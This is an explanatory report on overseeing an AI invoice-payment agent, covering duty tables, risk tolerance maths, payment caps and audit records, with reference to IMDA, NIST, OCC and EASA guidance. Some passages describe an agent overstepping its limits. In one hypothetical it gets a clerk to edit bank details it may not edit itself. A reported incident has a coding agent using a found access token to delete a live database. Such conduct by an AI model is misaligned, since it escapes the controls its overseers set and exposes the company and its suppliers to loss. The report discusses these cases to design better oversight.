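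IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. Read literally, that would require a person to approve all 2,000 invoices. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and it concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can require the overseer to give a written reason before approving or rejecting, while the facts are fresh.

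IMDA also wants organisations to audit their overseers, and suggests measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is accurate. If one payment in 100 is wrong, a perfect overseer will overrule only one per cent of payments. Organisations can distinguish a good overseer from an idle one by planting invoices with known errors, but not from the override rate alone. The three companies whose oversight arrangements IMDA describes don't report how many errors their reviewers catch.

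### The duty table for the invoice team

On the invoice team, the accounts-payable manager is the owner, one experienced clerk is the overseer and another is the deputy. An accountant from a different department is the reviewer. The overseer and deputy still use the agent, so neither checks a payment that depends on a delivery record they entered themselves.

| Situation | Who acts, and how | Who answers for what |
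|---|---|---|
| Routine payment | The agent prepares it; the overseer checks alerts and a sample before the four o'clock run | Overseer for the checks; owner for the overall error rate |
| Changed bank account | The overseer phones the supplier on a number already on file, then approves or rejects | Overseer for the call; owner for making sure the rule exists |
| A clerk doubts an invoice | The clerk puts it on hold and tells the overseer | Clerk for passing on what they noticed |
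| Several suspicious payments | The overseer suspends the agent; only the owner restarts it | Owner for the restart |
| Overseer absent | The deputy takes over; without a deputy, the agent prepares payments but sends none | Owner for arranging cover |
| Owner absent | A stand-in named in advance takes over; otherwise the finance director does | Whoever holds the role that day |
| Vendor update | The vendor gives notice; the reviewer reruns the tests; the overseer approves every payment until the agent passes | Vendor for the notice; owner for accepting the update |
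| The agent instructs a clerk | The clerk does it if it is part of their job and looks right, and otherwise refuses and tells the overseer | Owner for the instruction; clerk for what they could see was wrong |
| Quarterly test | The reviewer plants faulty invoices and reports the results | Reviewer for an honest report; finance director for acting on it |

The rule for absences follows IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The software should enforce it, because if everyone is ill, nobody will remember to switch the agent off. The deputy also needs regular practice, perhaps one week in four, because people who leave a process to an agent can forget how to do it by hand, as IMDA warns.

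For vendor updates, IMDA would allow a light review of small changes to the agent's instructions, but suggests that a new model may need a full one. Retesting should cover how the agent responds to pressure from colleagues as well as its accuracy on old forgeries. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), nine current models reviewed a fictional client's figures while other people pressed them to change their judgement. The models differed where professional norms left room for judgement, and when they gave way, it was mostly to people inside the firm. The researchers conclude that organisations have to test each model before deployment. The reviewer might therefore send the updated agent a message that appears to come from the finance director, asking it to release a blocked payment.

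An agent that gives people instructions creates a different risk, because it can get round its own limits by using their access. Suppose the company doesn't let the agent edit suppliers' bank details, and the agent asks a clerk to change them so that an invoice will match. If the clerk agrees, the agent has got the change made through the clerk's login. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A sensible extension is that an agent should not get a clerk to do anything the agent may not do alone, unless someone with the authority has approved that step. The clerk should treat the agent's messages as requests, and the company must not penalise a refusal made in good faith.

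### Testing the "see or stop" rule

The table seems to follow the principle that nobody is accountable for what they could neither see nor stop. This sounds fair and would protect a clerk who was on holiday when the forged $8,000 invoice went through, but the wording causes problems in other cases.

The rule protects only people who could neither detect a problem nor stop it, when lacking one of those abilities should be enough. The clerk who opened the forged invoice gets no protection because the clerk could have stopped it, even if nothing on the screen looked wrong.

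The rule is too lenient on the owner. The owner never saw the invoice and had no chance to stop the payment, because the agent paid by itself. But the owner could see that the agent was paying into changed accounts without a phone call, and could have ended that practice. The rule must therefore cover people who could see and stop the practice, as well as those who could see and stop the single payment, so that those with the most power over the agent are not the least accountable.

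A manager could also exploit the rule by not looking. An owner who never opens the monthly error report can truthfully say they saw nothing. The test should be what a person would have seen if they had done their job, and the company should be able to show that the report reached them.

If a forgery is too good for anyone to have detected, nobody deserves blame, but the owner still owes the finance director an explanation.

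Under a better version of the rule, people take the blame for a payment only if they could have seen the problem and stopped it, but the owner explains every loss. Whoever decides what the others can see and stop is responsible for that decision. The company can apply this rule before anything goes wrong by asking each person in the duty table to show the screen where they would notice the problem and the control they would use to stop it. If the overseer can't find the control, the finance director has to provide one or take over the duty.

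## Setting risk tolerance for a team that includes an AI system

The overseer on the invoice team can suspend the agent without asking anyone, but first needs to know how many wrong payments the company will tolerate. If the overseer stops the agent after every mistake, suppliers may wait weeks for their money. If nobody has set a limit, the agent will probably keep running until a loss is large enough to alarm someone. The finance director has to set that limit, which largely determines how much authority the agent can have.

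### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

NIST's online glossary entry *Risk Appetite* defines the term as the types and amount of risk an organisation "is willing to accept in its pursuit of value". The invoice company might accept small losses on routine payments to pay suppliers quickly, but refuse any risk of being unable to pay wages. Risk tolerance turns this broad attitude into a limit for one activity, such as losing no more than $5,000 a month to wrong payments.

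*Risk and risk management*, a page of a draft handbook from the security-standards organisation HITRUST, defines risk capacity as the most risk an organisation can absorb without disrupting its strategy and objectives. It advises keeping risk appetite and tolerance below capacity at all times. If a company has $400,000 in cash and needs $150,000 of it for wages, its capacity is at most $250,000. The finance director can raise the company's risk tolerance from $5,000 to $20,000 in a memo, but that doesn't increase its capacity.

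NIST is giving risk capacity more attention. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision that NIST published on October 22, explains how to incorporate the risks of individual systems into a risk profile of the whole enterprise. The draft covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) lists a better treatment of risk capacity among the changes, and NIST is accepting comments until December 7. NIST wants organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. For example, a finance director can weigh "$5,000 a month in wrong payments" against unpaid customer bills, but can do little with an "amber" rating for AI risk.

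### The Playbook's risk score

In entry Govern 1.3 of the Playbook, NIST describes a typical way to measure risk. An organisation estimates how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, and then multiplies the two:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

It then places the result on a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green.

NIST introduces this method by saying that AI risk tolerances range "from negligible to critical". Negligible means almost no risk, and critical means risks that could cause irredeemable human, reputational, financial or environmental losses. These are levels of risk more than levels of tolerance. If they were tolerances, a company with a "critical" tolerance would be willing to accept its own ruin. NIST's *Manage*, another chapter of the Playbook, could cause similar confusion when it recommends more oversight for AI systems "with lower risk tolerances". The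 advice is sound if it means watching a system more closely when the organisation can accept little loss from it. The invoice company can avoid this confusion by recording risk and tolerance separately. For payments into a changed bank account, for example, the risk is high and the tolerance is zero unless someone has phoned the supplier.

Multiplying impact by likelihood also hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare large one, which matters a great deal to a company of this size. Twenty wrong $1,500 payments a month produce an expected monthly loss of $30,000, and so does a one-in-100 chance each month of losing $3 million. The company could survive the small errors for several months while it fixed the agent, but the large loss would be 12 times its capacity. NIST allows organisations to combine impact and likelihood by judgement instead, and this difference is a good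 reason to do so for extreme losses.

### What makes one arrangement riskier than another

The same agent can be fairly safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another. Five variables account for most of the difference.

| Variable | Less risky | More risky |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of one error | The company orders $40 of unwanted stationery | A fraudster receives $8,000 |
| Reversibility | Payments wait until four o'clock and anyone can cancel them | Payments leave at once and the bank can't recall them |
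| Authority to act | The agent prepares payments | The agent sends payments and edits bank details |
| Volume | 50 invoices a month | 2,000 invoices a month |
| Quality of human checking | A clerk phones the supplier | A clerk reads "order matched" and clicks "approve" |

These variables affect one another. Higher volume means more errors and leaves less time to check each invoice, so checking usually gets worse too. Whether an error can be reversed depends on how soon somebody notices it. If a bank can recall a payment only within a day, that is no help when the first sign of trouble is a supplier's complaint three weeks later. Extra authority can also make a single error much more expensive, because an agent that wrongly changes a supplier's bank details will misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

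Human checking is the variable most likely to change without anyone deciding to change it. Calling the agent a team member might weaken that checking. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers reviewed drafts less carefully when they read that an "AI employee" had written them. A company that adds its agent to the organisation chart should therefore check that its reviewers still catch as many errors as before, even if the software is the same.

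### The Comptroller's framework for bank examiners

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners on November 4, 2026 that uses similar variables. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may consider include reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the scope of an agent's permissions. Operating volume may help determine how closely people need to be involved.

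The OCC says a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Banks may classify their uses of AI by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by "transfer of agency", rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Transfer of agency presumably means how much deciding and acting has passed from people to software. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

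By this reasoning, giving the invoice agent a better model would not in itself raise its risk class, but letting it send payments that it used to prepare would. This is mostly right, and it prevents a company from approving a dangerous tool because the tool is simple. Sophistication still matters, though, because a capable agent may be able to do more than its permissions suggest. The coding agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database, which a program that followed fixed rules would probably not have done. The company should therefore classify an agent by what it can reach as well as by what its job description allows.

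The OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The risk an AI system adds belongs under existing headings such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The invoice company should do the same, because a misdirected $1,500 costs the same whether a clerk or an agent sent it, and many wrong payments involve both. If the agent and the clerks had separate limits, the team could spend its time arguing about which limit a loss belongs under. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's board may still choose to set an AI risk appetite. That might help an organisation with many agents built on the same model, because a fault in the model could affect all of them at once.

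None of this binds banks. The OCC does not expect them to use the framework to assess their own AI systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A separate OCC regulation tells examiners not to criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance. The framework guides examiners' work, and they too have considerable discretion, since the OCC mostly writes that they "may use" it. Banks will probably prepare anyway, because they now know what examiners are likely to ask.

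### European aviation's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes transfer of agency in more detail. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the user. The last column below applies the scheme to accounts payable, although EASA did not design it for that purpose.

| Level | EASA's name | What the AI system does | Nearest case on the invoice team |
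|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Counts the month's invoices |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Flags doubtful invoices for a clerk |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Pays at four o'clock unless the overseer stops it |
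| 3 | Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Pays overnight with nobody on duty |

EASA (2024) introduced Level 2, the level for teams, as "human-AI teaming". The FAA, by contrast, advises against personifying AI systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists two sublevels, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). The personal essay *easa ai concept paper* explains that in cooperation the AI system helps a person reach that person's goal, while in collaboration the two pursue a shared goal. The invoice agent cooperates, because the company has fixed its tasks in advance. It would be closer to collaborating if it and a clerk worked out together how to settle a dispute with a supplier, each revising the plan as the other learned something new.

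At Level 1, a clerk decides on each flagged invoice and mainly needs to understand why the agent flagged it. At Level 2, the human oversees automatic payments and also needs an alert when something is wrong, a way to override the agent, and a way to recover afterwards. EASA includes all of these in its account of human oversight, along with training and clear responsibility, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. On the invoice team, abnormal conditions might be the last day of the financial year with two clerks off sick.

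At Level 3, people lose most of their chance to correct an error in time. EASA's latest proposal (2026), an expanded edition of its AI guidance that it released for comment in June, covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. With no one on hand to catch a bad decision, an organisation has to rely much more on testing before deployment, limits in the software, and monitoring for declining performance. Responsibility is also less obvious. In its conference paper, EASA lists "Who remains responsible" for decisions under advanced automation as a question that authorities should raise, but does not answer it.

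A lower-level system can carry more risk than a higher-level one. A Level 1 system that advises pilots on landing in fog could do far more harm than a Level 2 system that dims the cabin lights. EASA therefore wants the effort put into assurance (evidence that a system works safely) to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval. A finance team that phoned every supplier before every payment would hardly need to know its agent's error rate, but a team that checks one payment in ten would need to know it, because it relies entirely on the agent for the other nine.

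These levels are not yet binding rules. EASA's first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation.

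### The invoice team's limit

The invoice team can turn its tolerance into a target for the people who check payments. Suppose that the agent gets one per cent of its 2,000 monthly payments wrong, and that the company loses $1,500 on each one that nobody catches in time. Without any checks, the company loses 20 × $1,500 = $30,000 a month. With checks, the average loss is:

loss = invoices × error rate × cost of an error × (1 − catch rate)

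The catch rate is the share of all wrong payments that people stop. To keep the average loss within a tolerance of $5,000, the team can let through no more than 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or one-sixth, of the wrong payments, so its catch rate must be at least 83.3 per cent.

That target only keeps the average at $5,000. If errors occur independently, their number will vary from month to month, and the company will exceed $5,000 in any month when it misses four or more.

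| Catch rate | Average number missed | Average monthly loss | Share of months above $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $30,000 | Nearly all |
| 42% | 11.6 | $17,400 | Nearly all |
| 70% | 6 | $9,000 | 85% |
| 83.3% | 3.3 | $5,000 | 43% |
| 90% | 2 | $3,000 | 14% |
| 93% | 1.4 | $2,100 | 5% |

The finance director therefore has to decide whether the $5,000 is an average over the year or a limit that the team should stay within in 19 months out of 20. Reviewers have to catch 83.3 per cent to meet the average and about 93 per cent to meet the limit. An overseer who suspended the agent every time the monthly loss passed $5,000 would do so about five times a year even if the team met the 83.3 per cent target exactly.

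The table includes 42 per cent because most managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught about that share of errors. The figure may not apply to invoices, but a company that assumes 90 per cent without testing its reviewers expects them to do more than twice as well as those managers.

Reviewers also can't catch errors in payments they never look at. If they examine a random tenth of the invoices, their catch rate can't exceed ten per cent, however careful they are, and the average loss stays at $27,000 or more. If the software instead sends suspicious payments to reviewers who recognise 90 per cent of the errors they see, it has to select about 93 per cent of the wrong payments for the team to reach 83.3 per cent overall. A company that tests only the reviewers can easily overlook this selection, which matters as much as their skill.

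The company has other ways to meet the tolerance besides better checking. Without any human checks, the average loss would be $5,000 if the agent made only one mistake in 600 payments, or if it handled 333 invoices a month and left the rest to the clerks. The company could also let the agent prepare payments but not send them, although this helps only if the person who sends them examines them properly.

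Staying well below the tolerance may be worthwhile. Each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $300 a month, so if a clerk's time costs $40 an hour, extra checking saves the company money as long as each point takes less than seven and a half hours a month. Beyond that, the money would be better spent elsewhere. The HITRUST handbook also recognises this trade-off.

If the team's reviewers catch only 70 per cent, the company must deal with the extra $4,000. NIST gives four general options: mitigate the risk (here, by improving the checks), transfer it (by buying insurance), avoid it (by stopping the agent from paying) or accept it (by raising the tolerance to $9,000). NIST suggests reviewing tolerances regularly using monitoring results, so raising one isn't necessarily wrong. The finance director might reasonably do so if the agent saved $50,000 a month. But a tolerance that rises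 whenever losses do doesn't limit them, so the director should record the reason for any increase and not leave the decision to the owner, whose performance is meant to be judged against the limit.

### A cap on single payments

A tolerance set as a monthly average doesn't protect the company from a rare disaster. One forged invoice for $600,000 every ten years also costs $5,000 a month on average. The team could report no losses for nine years and appear well within its tolerance, then lose more than twice the company's capacity in a single payment.

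The company can prevent this by capping what the agent may pay without human approval. A $5,000 cap would keep any single unapproved payment within one month's tolerance. The forged $8,000 invoice would also have gone to a person, who would still have needed to check the bank details against a source other than the agent.

The company also needs limits on the total the agent can pay to one supplier and in one day, because a fraudster who learns about the cap can send ten invoices for $4,900, and an agent that malfunctions can pay a hundred genuine invoices twice. If invoices average $1,500, the agent normally pays about $150,000 a day. With a daily limit of $200,000, a fault that doubled every payment would cost at most $100,000 in a day, because half of the money sent before the limit took effect would be duplicates. That is 20 times the monthly tolerance, but such a fault should almost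 never happen, so the relevant comparison is with the company's capacity, and the loss is only two-fifths of that.

The OCC's framework likewise suggests that monitoring cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. Caps have the advantage of working without an estimate of how likely such events are.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The catch rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If reviewers stop 15 wrong payments in a month, there may have been 16 in total or 30, and the company won't know which until suppliers complain. Planted invoices help, but if reviewers catch 15 out of 20, the margin of error still puts the average loss anywhere between $3,000 and $12,000. To be about 95 per cent confident that the team meets its 83.3 per cent target, the company would need a result such as 90 caught out of 100, which takes more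 than a year at 20 planted invoices a quarter. Until then, the company would be wise to assume a lower catch rate and give the agent less authority.

Even an accurate catch rate can be misleading if some errors cost more than others. Suppose that 15 of the 20 monthly errors are duplicate payments that cost $500 each and the other five are forgeries that cost $4,500 each. The total is still $30,000 and the average $1,500. Reviewers who stop all the duplicates and two of the forgeries catch 17 of the 20 errors, or 85 per cent, which meets the target. But the three forgeries they miss cost $13,500, nearly three times the tolerance. This is plausible because an invoice good enough to fool the agent may well fool a person too. The company should measure the share of money that its reviewers save as well as the share of errors they find.

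Errors can also occur together. If the agent misreads a large supplier's new invoice layout, 40 payments might go wrong in a single day and cost $60,000, the whole year's tolerance. A reviewer who misses the problem on the first invoice will probably miss it on the fortieth. A second reviewer may help less than expected. Two people who each catch 70 per cent of errors would together catch 91 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, reducing the average loss from $9,000 to $2,700. If they look at the same screen and miss the same errors, the average loss stays at $9,000. The second reviewer is much more useful if they check different evidence, for example by comparing bank details with an old paper contract while the first compares the goods with the order.

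Updates can make all of these numbers obsolete. EASA lists model updates among the things that can affect a system's behaviour, and NIST uses the word "drift" for changes in performance over time. If a new model doubled the agent's error rate to two per cent, a team with a 90 per cent catch rate would lose $6,000 a month instead of $3,000, and would exceed its tolerance even though its reviewers were working as well as before. NIST suggests that organisations document how much drift is acceptable. The invoice team can calculate that, with a 90 per cent catch rate, the error rate can rise to 1.67 per cent, or 33 wrong payments a month, before the average loss reaches $5,000. A random sample of one payment in ten would be a poor way to detect such a rise, because it would contain on average about three errors instead of two.

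The calculation also counts only the company's losses. When the agent sent $8,000 to a fraudster, the real supplier waited three weeks for money it may have needed for wages. The agent could also send one supplier's bank details to another, or repeatedly reject genuine invoices from a firm with an unusual layout. Such harm to suppliers may cost the company nothing, so a team could stay within its $5,000 limit every month while doing real harm to the firms it deals with.

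### Who may accept a risk that others bear

NIST suggests that an organisation's management declare its risk tolerances. This is reasonable when the company's own money is at risk, because its owners appoint the management and benefit from what the agent saves. An unpaid supplier has no say in who manages the company and gets little of the benefit. NIST defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives, which fits poorly when somebody else bears the risk of pursuing the organisation's objectives.

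Businesses routinely impose risks on outsiders, but they aren't free to choose how large those risks are. A delivery company couldn't operate if it had to ask every pedestrian for permission, but its drivers need licences, its vans need insurance and the law sets speed limits. Aviation is stricter. EASA holds that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and an airline can't decide to tolerate more crashes because a new system saves fuel.

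No regulator has set a comparable limit for invoice agents, so the company has to set its own. A sensible minimum is that suppliers should be no worse off than they were when people did all the work. If the clerks used to get 0.6 per cent of payments wrong, that was 12 a month. With the agent and a 90 per cent catch rate, the figure is two, which is a clear improvement for suppliers as a group. Some suppliers may not benefit, however. If the agent has trouble with handwritten invoices, the two errors may nearly always affect small firms, which have the most difficulty waiting for payment.

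The company can take over part of the suppliers' risk by paying interest and bank charges whenever it pays them late. Those costs then count towards its own $5,000, which gives the finance director a reason to reduce them. Shifting risk onto suppliers is easier to abuse. A new contract clause that made suppliers bear the losses from forged invoices could bring the company's figure below $5,000 without preventing a single wrong payment. An insurer that takes on the same risk, by contrast, agrees to it and charges for it. NIST asks organisations to document the risks that remain for those who acquire or use an AI system, but suppliers do neither, so the company has to extend that record to them on its own initiative.

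Some harms, such as a leaked account number or a false suspicion of fraud, are hard to express in dollars and need their own limits. The company might decide, for example, that no supplier should wait more than two working days after reporting a missing payment, and that a person must review any suspicion of fraud before the agent acts on it. NIST also recommends giving the people affected by an AI system a way to report harm and contest its results. The company could start by calling a few small suppliers before it sets these limits, since they know better than the finance director how long they can go without being paid.

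## Records of the team arrangement, its risks and its outcomes

The real supplier complains about the forged $8,000 invoice three weeks after the agent paid it. By then the vendor may have updated the agent, the finance director may have changed its limits, and the clerk who opened the invoice may not remember it. To find out what went wrong, the company needs separate records of what it allowed the agent to do on the day of the payment, what the agent and the clerks did, and whether anyone had foreseen this kind of fraud.

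### Three kinds of record and the inventory that links them

| Record | Question it answers | Who writes it, and when | What it could contain about the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | What did the company agree to? | The owner, before the agent starts work and after every change | Whether a changed bank account required a phone call |
| Activity log | Who did what? | Software, as each action happens | When the agent matched the invoice, and which clerk opened it and for how long |
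| Risk register and incident reports | What might go wrong, and what did? | The owner at each review; whoever finds a problem | Whether anyone had listed forged bank details as a risk, and what they decided to do |

The records are most useful together. For example, an investigator checking whether somebody broke a rule when making a payment into a new account needs the configuration record to see whether a phone call was required, and the log to see whether anyone made one.

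An AI system inventory connects these records. NIST's Playbook describes it as an organised database that may include a system's documentation, incident response plans, links to its software and contact names. The invoice company could give its agent an identifier, such as AP-01, and use it in every record. An investigator who starts with a payment number can then find AP-01 in the log, look it up in the inventory, and open the configuration record that applied on the day of the payment. This only works if the company keeps old versions of that record with their dates, so that the investigator doesn't judge a November payment by December's rules.

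NIST suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory of AI systems. It prefers that the inventory cover every system, because a partial one may not provide the same value. A company that compiles its inventory from team charts will miss any agent that people rely on but nobody designated as a team member, so it would do better to start with software accounts and vendors' bills.

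The entry for AP-01 has to use the same units and time periods as the company's other entries if the risk register is to feed into an enterprise-wide risk profile, as it does in Witte's draft.

### What the Playbook asks organisations to document

Under Govern 3.2, NIST asks about the level of human involvement in decisions and how far the organisation has clarified "roles, responsibilities, and delegated authorities". A delegated authority is permission for a person or system to do something on the organisation's behalf, such as send a payment.

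A useful answer to the question about human involvement specifies who checks what, whether they check before or after the money leaves, and what they can do if they find a problem. "A human is in the loop" barely answers the question. On the invoice team, the overseer approves every payment above $5,000 and checks a tenth of the others before four o'clock. A new clerk could follow that instruction, and a reviewer could test whether the overseer had followed it.

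Other entries in the same chapter give a longer list for AI systems in general, including the business justification, assumptions and limitations, test results, the alternatives that the organisation evaluated, and plans for monitoring and change. The alternatives are easy to leave out, but if the company considered letting the agent prepare payments without sending them, the record should explain why it rejected that option, so that the finance director can reconsider it after a fraud. The list also includes upstream and downstream dependencies, which for the agent include the delivery records that clerks enter. A description of the software alone would not mention those records.

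In the Playbook's *Manage* chapter, NIST also says organisations should document how they set risk tolerances, how they accept risks, and which risks remain. It names "regular tracking of human-AI teaming configurations" as a risk control, which treats the team arrangement as something that, like the model, can change and needs monitoring. But NIST does not supply a form for describing a configuration, so organisations have to design or borrow one.

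### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's draft templates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Unlike the Playbook, it contains requirements, and an independent auditor can certify a company that meets them. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, assess the systems' possible effects on people and society, and keep documents as evidence that it has done so. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews, and record what it did about any failure to meet the standard.

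An annex lists 38 controls, including defined roles, event logs, a way for staff to report concerns, and a division of responsibilities between the company and its suppliers. The company must produce a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it has excluded the rest.

This suits the invoice company better than a technical standard would, because it covers the organisation as well as the software. However, none of the 38 controls specifically covers AI systems that work as members of a team. A company could assign roles for its AI systems in general and pass an audit without writing down how one team of six divides its checks with an agent.

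NIST's newest templates don't fill this gap. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July, provide one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight fields:

- identifying information
- intended use
- usage rights and restrictions
- design
- training
- evaluation
- maintenance and monitoring
- governance

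NIST's draft requires only the identifying information. It leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature. It even excludes filters that check a model's output.

NIST's original topic included systems as a possibility, but the agency proposed narrowing it to datasets and models, according to its *Extended Outline* (2025). CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the US advocacy group has asked for more guidance on whole systems and clearer advice on how often to update documents.

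Even if a vendor completed all eight fields, the invoice company would know which model it had bought and how well the model did in tests, but not who on the team could stop it. The draft lets anyone write a "profile" that adds fields for a particular use, so a trade association could add fields for roles and limits. But the templates are for documents that organisations publish, and the company shouldn't publish its agent's payment limits, because a fraudster could then stay just below them. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal documentation to be more thorough than public documentation. The company can link the vendor's model document to AP-01 in the inventory and write its own record of the team.

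### A configuration record for the invoice team

Hughes and Habli, who classified the teams in 54 experiments, end their paper with a 12-question checklist that covers much of what the templates omit. Six of the questions cover the number of people and AI systems in the team, where the team works, its goal, the roles of the people, the roles of the AI systems, and how the people and AI systems interact. The other six cover interdependence, role structure, leadership, communication, physical distribution and life span.

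The checklist is intended as a starting point for researchers who report experiments. It has no questions about owners, limits or risk, which matter little in a laboratory game but a great deal when the agent can spend money. A configuration record can add questions on these subjects to those in the checklist.

| Field | Entry for AP-01, version 4 |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice-matching software; the inventory lists the vendor and model version |
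| Goal | Pay suppliers correctly and on time |
| Team | Six people and one AI agent in accounts payable, with no planned end date |
| How they work together | In sequence: clerks enter deliveries, the agent matches invoices and prepares payments, the overseer checks |
| Communication | Anyone with a doubt tells the overseer |
| The agent may | Pay up to $5,000 per invoice into accounts already on file, up to $10,000 a day per supplier and $200,000 a day in total |
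| The agent may not | Edit bank details, release a payment on hold, or ask a clerk to do either |
| Human involvement | The overseer approves payments above $5,000, phones the supplier about any changed account, and checks alerts and one in ten other payments before four o'clock |
| People | Owner, stand-in, overseer, deputy and reviewer, each by name |
| Risk tolerance | Average losses of $5,000 a month; no supplier waits more than two working days after reporting a missing payment |
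| Review | Every quarter, and after any change on the trigger list |
| Agreement | Signatures of the finance director and everyone named, with the date |

The rows about goals, work and communication help the owner notice when the arrangement has changed even though the software hasn't. Suppose clerks begin asking the agent how to settle disputes with suppliers. The work is then no longer a simple sequence, and the team's checks, which apply only to payments, don't cover the agent's advice. No permission has changed, so a record of permissions alone would still look accurate.

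Names are better than job titles alone because they make it easier to notice when someone has left. If the deputy leaves, a record that lists only "deputy overseer" will still look complete.

### A risk-register entry

Each entry in the register also has to describe something that could happen on this team, because nobody can act on a general category of risk. The review by Ahmed and colleagues sorts the risks of human-AI collaboration into six groups that the owner could use as prompts: trust miscalibration (relying on a system too much or too little), cognitive burden, accountability gaps, capability erosion, goal misalignment, and anxiety or stress caused by the technology. Under capability erosion, for example, the owner might ask whether anyone could still pay 2,000 invoices by hand.

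| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The overseer approves a wrong payment because the screen shows only the agent's own evidence |
| Group | Trust miscalibration |
| Likelihood | The overseer missed 5 of 20 planted errors in the last test |
| Impact | About $1,500 per missed payment, and a supplier waits for its money |
| Expected loss | $7,500 a month if every wrong payment reaches the overseer; the tolerance is $5,000 |
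| Response | Mitigate: by January 15, display the bank details from the signed contract beside each invoice |
| Temporary acceptance | The finance director accepts up to $7,500 a month until February 28 |
| Risk owner | The accounts-payable manager |
| Next check | 40 planted errors, spread over January and February |

The expiry date on the acceptance is probably the most useful item. Without it, a temporary exception becomes the normal limit once people stop thinking about it. The owner should also look for side effects of the response. Ahmed and colleagues warn that fixing one of these risks can worsen another. For instance, detailed explanations can overload people until they rely on the system more. Adding a contract to the screen gives the overseer independent evidence but also adds to what they have to read.

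### Attribution in shared work

A log can show who did what only if the agent has its own account. If the agent works through a clerk's login, every payment it makes will appear under the clerk's name. Separate accounts mostly solve this problem, but if a clerk corrects a delivery record at the agent's request, the log will correctly attribute the change to the clerk and omit the request. Each log entry should therefore record who requested the action, who carried it out, and which versions of the model and configuration record were in use at the time.

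The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, includes code from thousands of contributors. Under its rules, contributors who use an AI tool should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The human must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

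The scholarly journals have a similar rule, letting authors use AI systems but accepting only people as authors. Unlike the journals, the kernel project also records which tool was used, so if one model turns out to produce a certain kind of bug, maintainers can search for everything it helped to write. The invoice company could do the same if it found that one version of its agent had misread a supplier's layout.

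On the invoice team, each payment could carry a "prepared by" label with AP-01 and its version, and an "approved by" label with a clerk's name. Nobody approves the routine payments outside the sample, so their "approved by" label should stay blank. If the software fills in the overseer's name by default, the overseer will seem to have approved some 1,800 payments a month that they never saw, and will be the obvious person to blame for the wrong ones.

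An honest "Assisted-by" label still doesn't show how much the AI contributed, which could be anything from a corrected typo to an entire program. A sign-off shows that somebody accepted responsibility for the work, but that person may not have read it.

### Measures to track over time

Four measures can show whether the arrangement is getting better or worse, though each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | What to record with it |
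|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether people ever disagree with the agent | The same rate can reflect good or bad judgement | Whether each override turned out to be right |
| Share of planted errors caught | Whether checking works | Planted errors may be easier to spot, or more common, than real ones | How each error was made and how many were in the sample |
| Near misses | Weak points that haven't yet cost money | A rise may reflect better reporting | How each report arose |
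| Changes that trigger a review | Whether the record is out of date | Some changes leave no trace | The date of the last full review |

Suppose that the overseer rejects 20 of 2,000 payments in both October and November, an override rate of one per cent each month. If 18 of the payments rejected in October were real errors but only six of those rejected in November were, the overseer's judgement has become much worse or the agent has improved, and a reader could not detect either change from the override rate. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all payments or only those reviewed. If the overseer reviewed only 250 payments in a month, that month's 20 rejections are eight per cent of the payments reviewed.

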